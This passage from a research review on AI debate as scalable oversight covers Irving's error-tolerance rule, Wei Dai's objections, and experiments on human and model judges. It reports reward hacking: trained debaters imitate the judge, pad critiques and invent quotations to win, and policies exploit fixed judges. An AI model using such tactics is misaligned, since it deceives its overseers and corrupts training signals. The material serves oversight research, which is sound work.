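3. To find out whether a leaf question is in R, they ask Cliff. They restore him from the snapshot each time, so he can't remember earlier questions.
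4. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob may set the answer to any leaf question that Cliff rejects.

If Cliff had a memory, he could accept everything during the check and reject far more questions afterwards. Restoring him prevents this by making his decision depend only on the question. The check uses no human judgments, since only Cliff has to answer. If ε is 1% and the developers draw 1,000 questions, Cliff rejects ten or fewer on average if he keeps to the limit, and about 50 if he rejects 5% of questions. But the developers can run this check only if they know μ well enough to draw questions from it.

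Alice and Bob both act after the snapshot, so they can predict what Cliff will reject. Alice can choose an argument that avoids those questions. This doesn't help her defend a false claim, because an unbounded Bob can still make R the set of questions the judge really gets wrong.

The main difficulty is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance. A dispute about reports in milligrams may arise only after many rounds, but the snapshot has to contain a policy for such reports from the start. Irving suggests it may be possible to build Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how.

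The obstacle is that the same question can come up in different branches. Suppose the developers give half of Bob's allowance to a branch about the north of the town and half to a branch about the south, and both branches depend on the report for one reservoir. If Cliff rejects the report in one branch and accepts it in the other, his decisions don't correspond to any single set R. To keep them consistent, a decision in the north branch has to apply in the south branch too and count against a shared allowance, even though the debate follows only one branch.

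Irving's result also assumes unbounded debaters. With realistic limits, he says, the equilibrium can account only for sets of questions that have an efficient description. "Reports in milligrams" is easy to describe, but a thousand unrelated mistakes may have no short description, so Bob might be unable to reject them all. Alice would also find such mistakes hard to learn, though she needs only enough of them to win. Irving's intuition was that "something meaningful can still be said" about limited debaters, but he was not confident.

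### Later work on the protocol

Irving hoped to combine his rule with a recursive protocol then in preparation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate the following month, but its July 2026 version still treats the judge's answers as the truth. UK AISI's list of research problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, asks whether the estimator could prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias.

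*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives Bob a different veto. He can reject Alice's whole argument if its sensitivity ρ is too high, but he can't change the judge's answers. Bob can defeat a claim that rests on 50 reports out of 99 with either veto. The claim about the school depends on a single report, so it is wrong only as often as that one answer is. Its ρ is therefore 1, the lowest value possible for a claim that depends on any evidence. The claim passes the sensitivity test, but with Irving's veto Bob can overwrite the one answer and win.

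Tolerating errors in any small set of answers is therefore a stronger requirement than having a low ρ. The paper shows that if a result survives any change to a fraction ε of M's answers, ρ is at most about 1/ε, so a result that tolerates changes to 10% of the answers has a ρ of at most about 10. The claim about the school shows that a low ρ doesn't guarantee any such tolerance.

Chen and colleagues use the stronger requirement in their single-prover protocol. They measure ε over the questions that M itself asks, so a rare subject is no longer a problem. If M asks about 99 reports, a tolerance of 10% covers nine of them, even if people rarely read reports from that town. When one answer determines the next question, they count only the answers that someone changes, not the new questions that follow. M must be fixed in advance, so the prover has less room to steer than Alice has when she chooses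 her own subclaims.

Separate questions can still rest on the same evidence. If one badly calibrated instrument produced all 99 water reports, the judge could read every report correctly and the claim could still be false. Bob's allowance doesn't protect against this, because it covers a small fraction of wrong answers, and all 99 answers that M combines would be correct. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises a related problem for prover-estimator debate, whose original construction for stable arguments needs independent evidence for each subclaim. Calls to the oracle can't verify that independence.

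### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants experiments to check the assumption, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving offered two partial solutions. The first is to put more effort into answering some questions, for instance by giving teams of experts more time, and compare their answers with the judge's. He said this would give "some purchase on ε" if developers also know μ, which he called hard. To show with 95% confidence that the judge disagrees with the experts on at most 0.1% of questions, developers would need about 3,000 comparisons with no disagreements. Even then, the judge's error rate could be as high as 0.1% plus the experts' own error rate, which would still be unknown. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, experts also disagree about some subtasks in alignment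 research, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

Irving's other suggestion was to choose ε based on competitiveness rather than safety. Developers would increase Bob's allowance until the system stopped making progress on its task, then reduce it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the highest error rate the task can tolerate, but the judge's error rate may be higher. If useful arguments about water can tolerate only a 3% error rate and the judge is wrong on 10% of the questions, this procedure sets ε to about 3% and false claims can still win.

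Dai next objected by analogy with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, but Dai imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can, and measuring ε over all programs with equal weight. If Alice makes a claim about one program and can't prove it herself, she has to rely on the oracle. But Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the total. Dai assumed that Bob chooses R after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

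Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε. In the analogy, the same problem appears as the town whose 99 reports are lost among a million. This problem doesn't arise if μ covers only questions relevant to the debate and enough of them support Alice's side. But such a μ is close to the induced distribution, where the judge's accuracy is hardest to establish.

Dai had already raised a broader worry in the comments on the safety case sketch. Debate could present people, or the models that simulate them, with questions unlike any they have considered. They might give confused answers, or need a long time and some philosophical reflection to work out what they think. A debater might also find an input that affects a person the way a jailbreak affects a language model. Dai expected this during training as well as after deployment.

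A defender of the sketch replied that developers would keep the questions similar in deployment and continue training the simulated judges. Dai thought this would be hard. Irving broadly agreed with the concern and conceded that a protocol that reports uncertainty won't be competitive if the questions people need AI advice on are too far from familiar ones and debaters can't work up to them from there.

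Dai saw philosophy as people's general way of dealing with unfamiliar questions, and thought it was slow. He also thought it depends on its own history, because people who accept a wrong argument are hard to talk out of it. He gave the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example. He hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but doubted that the process could withstand much outside pressure. Debaters trained to win would apply such pressure, and an early mistake could affect many later answers.

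Irving was more optimistic about solving the philosophical problems that matter, and about how much people could achieve without solving them. Dai objected to his comparison of imperfect theories with Newtonian physics, since a debate system whose judges answered physics questions with Newtonian mechanics could be disastrous, especially with adversaries around. Irving replied that people could limit AI to questions within the known limits of their theories, even if the AI knew better ones. He accepted that this plan depends on the world being forgiving enough. It fails if several AIs are competing and an AI needs the better theory to keep up. He thought Bob's veto was meant to make people more likely to notice which questions they can't settle and use AI for others.

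Another commenter distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from those with no true answer, and put much of ethics in the second group. For questions in that group, ε has no meaning until someone decides what counts as a mistake. The standard could be the answer the judge would give after long reflection, but Dai's doubts about philosophy apply to that standard too.

### Richer models of human error

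Roger Dearnaley, also commenting on the post, thought that a single ε leaves out too much. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, for example through flattery. Their error rate also depends on their skill and the difficulty of the task. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Dearnaley wanted AI systems to study these patterns and compensate for them as part of learning what people value.

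That proposal needs an AI that already wants to do such research well. Dearnaley therefore suggested first working out how well aligned an AI must be for its research to produce a better-aligned successor. Developers would then test whether their AI meets that standard, perhaps with the help of debate, and repeat the process with each successor.

A more detailed model of judges' errors could make Bob's veto more precise. If judges make most of their mistakes late in the day, developers could let Bob overwrite more of the answers from those hours and fewer of the others. But if the model leaves out a cause of error, Bob won't be allowed to overwrite enough of the answers it affects. Irving's cruder assumption doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are.

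*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models some of the causes that Dearnaley lists. The chance that a person does a check correctly depends on effort, mental load and expertise, and fatigue limits the number of checks. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but give a true claim more chances to fail and leave less effort for each check. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the paper's targets for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort doesn't. The mental loads in this example are assumptions, and the paper's simulations use language models in place of people.

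*Can we trust the judge* makes an untested proposal to have a third AI predict which subclaims are likely to exploit a human bias. The AI would learn from a collection of psychology experiments and either hide risky subclaims from the judge or attach a warning to them. Unlike Irving's rule, the proposal doesn't limit how many subclaims the AI may block, so false alarms could keep the judge from seeing a true argument.

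The proposal also includes a way to measure the judges, using a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true subclaims accepted) − z(share of false subclaims accepted),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true subclaims and 16% of false ones scores about 2. One who accepts 90% of both scores 0, because that judge can't tell them apart. Calculating the score requires subclaims whose truth is already known, so it is subject to Dai's objection about measuring ε.

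## What experiments show about judges

Since 2023, researchers have tested human and model judges on many questions with known answers, which are needed to measure ε or d′. Most of these experiments measure how often a judge picks the right side of a whole debate, and most use debaters that were not trained against that judge. The arguments for debate depend instead on the judge's error rate on the leaf questions that trained debaters choose.

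### Debates about a hidden story

The first of these studies, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), used human debaters and human judges. The judges answered multiple-choice questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong in half of the cases.

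Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without help. The debaters were slightly adapted to a judge, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model judge found most convincing. This selection made judges more accurate because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

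In these debates, the honest debater can often win by finding the decisive sentence in the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the improvement therefore came from debaters finding evidence, and that part is a poor measure of how well judges weigh arguments.

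Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who always sides with the consultant is right only half the time. Some model judges came close to doing this. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an earlier one that believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a harder baseline, in which the judge answers the question directly. All their judges were models, and their tasks included mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than answering directly. It could make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters.

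### People judging contested claims

Experiments that hide a story from the judges test people who know nothing about the question. Judges who firmly believe something false are a harder case, and two recent studies recruited such judges.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued both sides, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions.

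Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants who argued for a false answer talked judges out of a correct one about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Debate was less effective at correcting judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, a debate in which one side argued for the truth corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those who were at least 70% confident.

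Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. About half of the 507 judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after consultancy.

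Confidence was a useful but limited guide to which verdicts to trust. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but just over a quarter of the verdicts met that threshold. Some of the remaining apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside experts checked them.

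The debaters in both studies followed written instructions and had no chance to learn which arguments worked on these judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average-case accuracy, not accuracy on claims an adversary could find.

### Confident in a wrong answer

People who supervise an AI system usually know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, published in March 2026.

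Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggested that people can supervise a model by questioning it. The reanalysis covered 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

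One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives 55% correct. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the pair gets 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. The pair scores higher than either would alone, even though the person never catches a model error on a question they couldn't answer themselves. On those questions, the pair is only as accurate as the model.

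The message counts don't prove this explanation, since people may talk longer about harder questions. But the pattern was absent on QuALITY, where people hadn't read the story and had no knowledge of their own to use. It appeared again on MMLU when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than people who chatted with it (69%). People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

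The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they:

1. said how likely each of two answers was
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"
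3. gave new probabilities
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. This made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, which was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

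Researching GPT-4's answers also made people more confident in the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but how much depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and research exposes 20% of the wrong ones and never contradicts a right one. Finding no contradiction should raise confidence from 75% to about 79%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 63%, because confidence in one in five of them drops to zero. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were giving weak searches too much weight.

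The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. The suggestions reduced this difference by making people less confident in the model's right answers without making them more sceptical of its wrong ones. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the answer.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols with lay judges, and no debates with several turns, so their results don't show that debate fails. Their results show that a protocol should have to beat the baseline of simply trusting a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten that baseline with a frontier model. The wrong answers in their experiments were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to fool the participants.

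### How closely model judges match people

A simulated judge has to predict people's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Experiments usually compare the accuracy of models and people, which is a poor measure of whether their verdicts agree.

Rahman and colleagues gave model judges personas that matched people's backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. If the debates were comparable, the judges with personas must have disagreed with people on at least 8.4% of claims. The models without personas were about as accurate as people but could still have disagreed with them on up to about 60% of the true-or-false claims, because each group was wrong about 30% of the time and may have been wrong on different claims.

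The table shows how accurate people and models were before and after a debate in experiments by Carro and colleagues. The researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13% | 8% |
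| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief | 4% | 20% |

Telling a model to believe something may not reproduce the way a person holds a belief, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 without instructions could be due to chance. Still, a developer who used one of these models in place of the people would be training debaters for a different audience.

Discussion among copies of one simulated judge could strengthen a shared error. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

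Giving judges the correct answer may not make them reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) had three OpenAI models assess other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges could see the correct answer, but their majority verdicts agreed only weakly with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.16 and 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead.

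Model judges are also known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text they wrote themselves. Elasky and colleagues tested how judges respond to a critic, using five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three pairs. In those, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the false answers than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones.

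In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked much less once a critic was present, and summarised its objections as testimony. Narrowing a dispute to one leaf question loses its main benefit if the judge stops checking.

### Training against a fixed judge

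All of these debaters were untrained or had adapted only slightly to a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates about stories that the model judging them could not see, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. This supports the hope that competition favours the truth, at least when debaters can quote evidence that settles the question.

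*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* applied much stronger pressure. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. In a baseline, the judge assessed Alice's answer without any criticism from Bob.

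Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight of the judge's verdicts for each reward didn't prevent these problems.

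With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about equally well throughout training. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. More importantly, it didn't fall afterwards. On questions without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a protocol whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer than one where they have to stop at the right moment.

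This result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a low word limit makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error.

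When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Training can therefore produce good answers even as the judge gets worse at evaluating critiques.

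In another test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. Convincing this judge that a claim was false therefore required a different skill from recognising that it was false.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how a judge's errors change when there is no opponent. Wang trained two small Qwen models to solve school mathematics problems, using fixed model judges to give the rewards. Each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table shows the share of the smaller model's wrong answers that each of three judges accepted.

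| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% |

The judges hadn't changed, so their error rates rose because training had changed the answers they saw. This is the shift from a natural to an induced distribution, and it gives a minimum for C, the bound on that shift. The share of wrong answers that the middle judge accepted rose to about 3.2 times its earlier level, so C was at least 3.2. It could be far larger for particular kinds of mistake.

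Many of the accepted mistakes were simple. In one solution, the steps were correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, but the largest of these judges accepted the solution. A critic could have pointed to that sum, and debate is supposed to bring this kind of simple check to the judge.

Better judges were fooled less, but even the best eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. None of the judges' rewards clearly improved the models' accuracy on new problems. Rewards from an answer key improved the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges' errors had prevented learning that was otherwise possible. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

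### Whole debates and leaf questions

For an argument with three levels and ρ = 2, the stability bound for prover-estimator debate allows one mistake in 160 at each leaf, or about 0.6%. The table compares this limit with results from some of the experiments.

| Experiment | What the judge decided | Judge's errors | Training against a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Answer about a hidden story | People 12%, models 24% | Best of 16 arguments |
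| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a COVID-19 claim is true | People 30% | None |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements is true | People 42% | None |
| Recchia and colleagues | Which of two answers is right | People 26–27% | None |
| Wang | Whether a final answer is right | Up to 99% of wrong answers accepted | Reinforcement learning, no opponent |

These figures are far above 0.6%, but nobody can convert them into leaf error rates. A judge who picks the right side in 90% of debates may be right about almost every small claim but lose track of how the claims fit together. Or the judge may be poor at checking claims and prefer the more fluent debater, who happens to be right 90% of the time. Recursive debate would help the first judge by removing the need to follow the whole argument. The second judge would fail once training made both debaters fluent.

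In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when a judge rejects a solution, researchers usually check whether the judge noticed that something was wrong, but pay much less attention to whether the judge found the actual error. Their collection includes arguments that reach the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason, which researchers can use to test whether judges find the actual error.

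The collection also comes close to providing leaf questions. In law, surgery and Lojban, experts labelled individual sentences in model-written solutions as correct or flawed. About 4,000 of these sentences come from questions that the experts considered reliable. If a judge made no mistakes on 3,840 independent questions, researchers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,280, the requirement for three levels with ρ = 4. Even with a perfect score, the collection would be barely large enough if its sentences were independent. It is too small because the sentences come from only about 370 solutions, and errors within a solution are related. Also, no debater chose the sentences to mislead anyone.

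*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had models debate subjective questions, which have no answer key, so it could not measure the judge's accuracy. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the properties of the human judgments used in training as "strikingly under-examined".

### A test of leaf accuracy

Researchers could measure the missing figure directly with the following design, which combines methods from these experiments. Contract law would be a suitable subject because experts can usually settle small questions about a given contract.

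1. Give a group of people ordinary questions about contracts, and train a simulated judge on their answers.
2. Train two debaters against the simulated judge with a recursive protocol, saving copies of them at several stages.
3. Have each saved pair debate new contracts, and draw a random sample of the leaf questions they reach.
4. Mix these with ordinary questions and put them to new human judges, who can't tell which are which. Put the same questions to the simulated judge.
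5. Have several experts settle each question independently, with as much time and access to the full contract as they need.

The new judges matter because the debaters may have learned to exploit quirks of the simulated judge that people don't share. Comparing the three sets of answers measures both gaps in the safety case, between people and the truth and between the simulated judge and people, on the same induced distribution. The increase in errors compared with ordinary questions also gives a lower bound on C.

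Researchers should have several people answer each question, to separate random errors from systematic ones. They can then use signal detection theory to see how training has changed the judges' performance.

Besides d′, the theory provides a measure of how readily judges accept claims, whether true or false:

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)].

A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting claims. The table gives an invented example.

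| Judges' answers | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 10% | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| After training, case A | 99% | 27% | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| After training, case B | 95% | 27% | 2.3 | −0.5 |

Judges accept 27% of false claims in both cases, but for different reasons. In case A, they can tell true from false as well as before but have become too lenient, so stricter instructions might be enough. In case B, the debaters have found claims that are harder to judge, and stricter judges would also reject more true claims. The judges would need better evidence or training, or the protocol would have to avoid giving them such claims.

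Researchers would have to calculate d′ separately for different kinds of question. A high overall score could hide a small group of questions on which judges accept 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones. On those questions d′ would be about −1.7, and training would reward debaters for finding them. Asking judges how confident they are would show whether they can recognise these questions. If confidence falls where errors rise, a protocol could set the doubtful answers aside. UK AISI also suggests giving more weight to confident ratings, but this would do harm on questions where judges are confidently wrong.

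Researchers could use the same debates to estimate stability by rewording some leaf questions, or reversing a few of the judges' answers, and measuring how often the final result changes. In its agenda, UK AISI calls for experiments on how small disturbances affect oversight protocols with human participants.

Comparing the rewards for honest and dishonest play would also be useful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes the agent score difference, which measures how strongly a protocol favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. The prime-counting game showed that the judge's error rate alone doesn't determine this.

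Confirming an error rate below one in 160 would take about 480 independent leaf questions without a mistake, and the experts' own error rate would have to be much lower. The researchers would also have to repeat the test after further training, since debaters may find weaknesses that earlier copies missed. On the disputed subtasks that Bowkis and colleagues expect in alignment research, the test could show that training had changed people's answers, but not whether it had made them less accurate.
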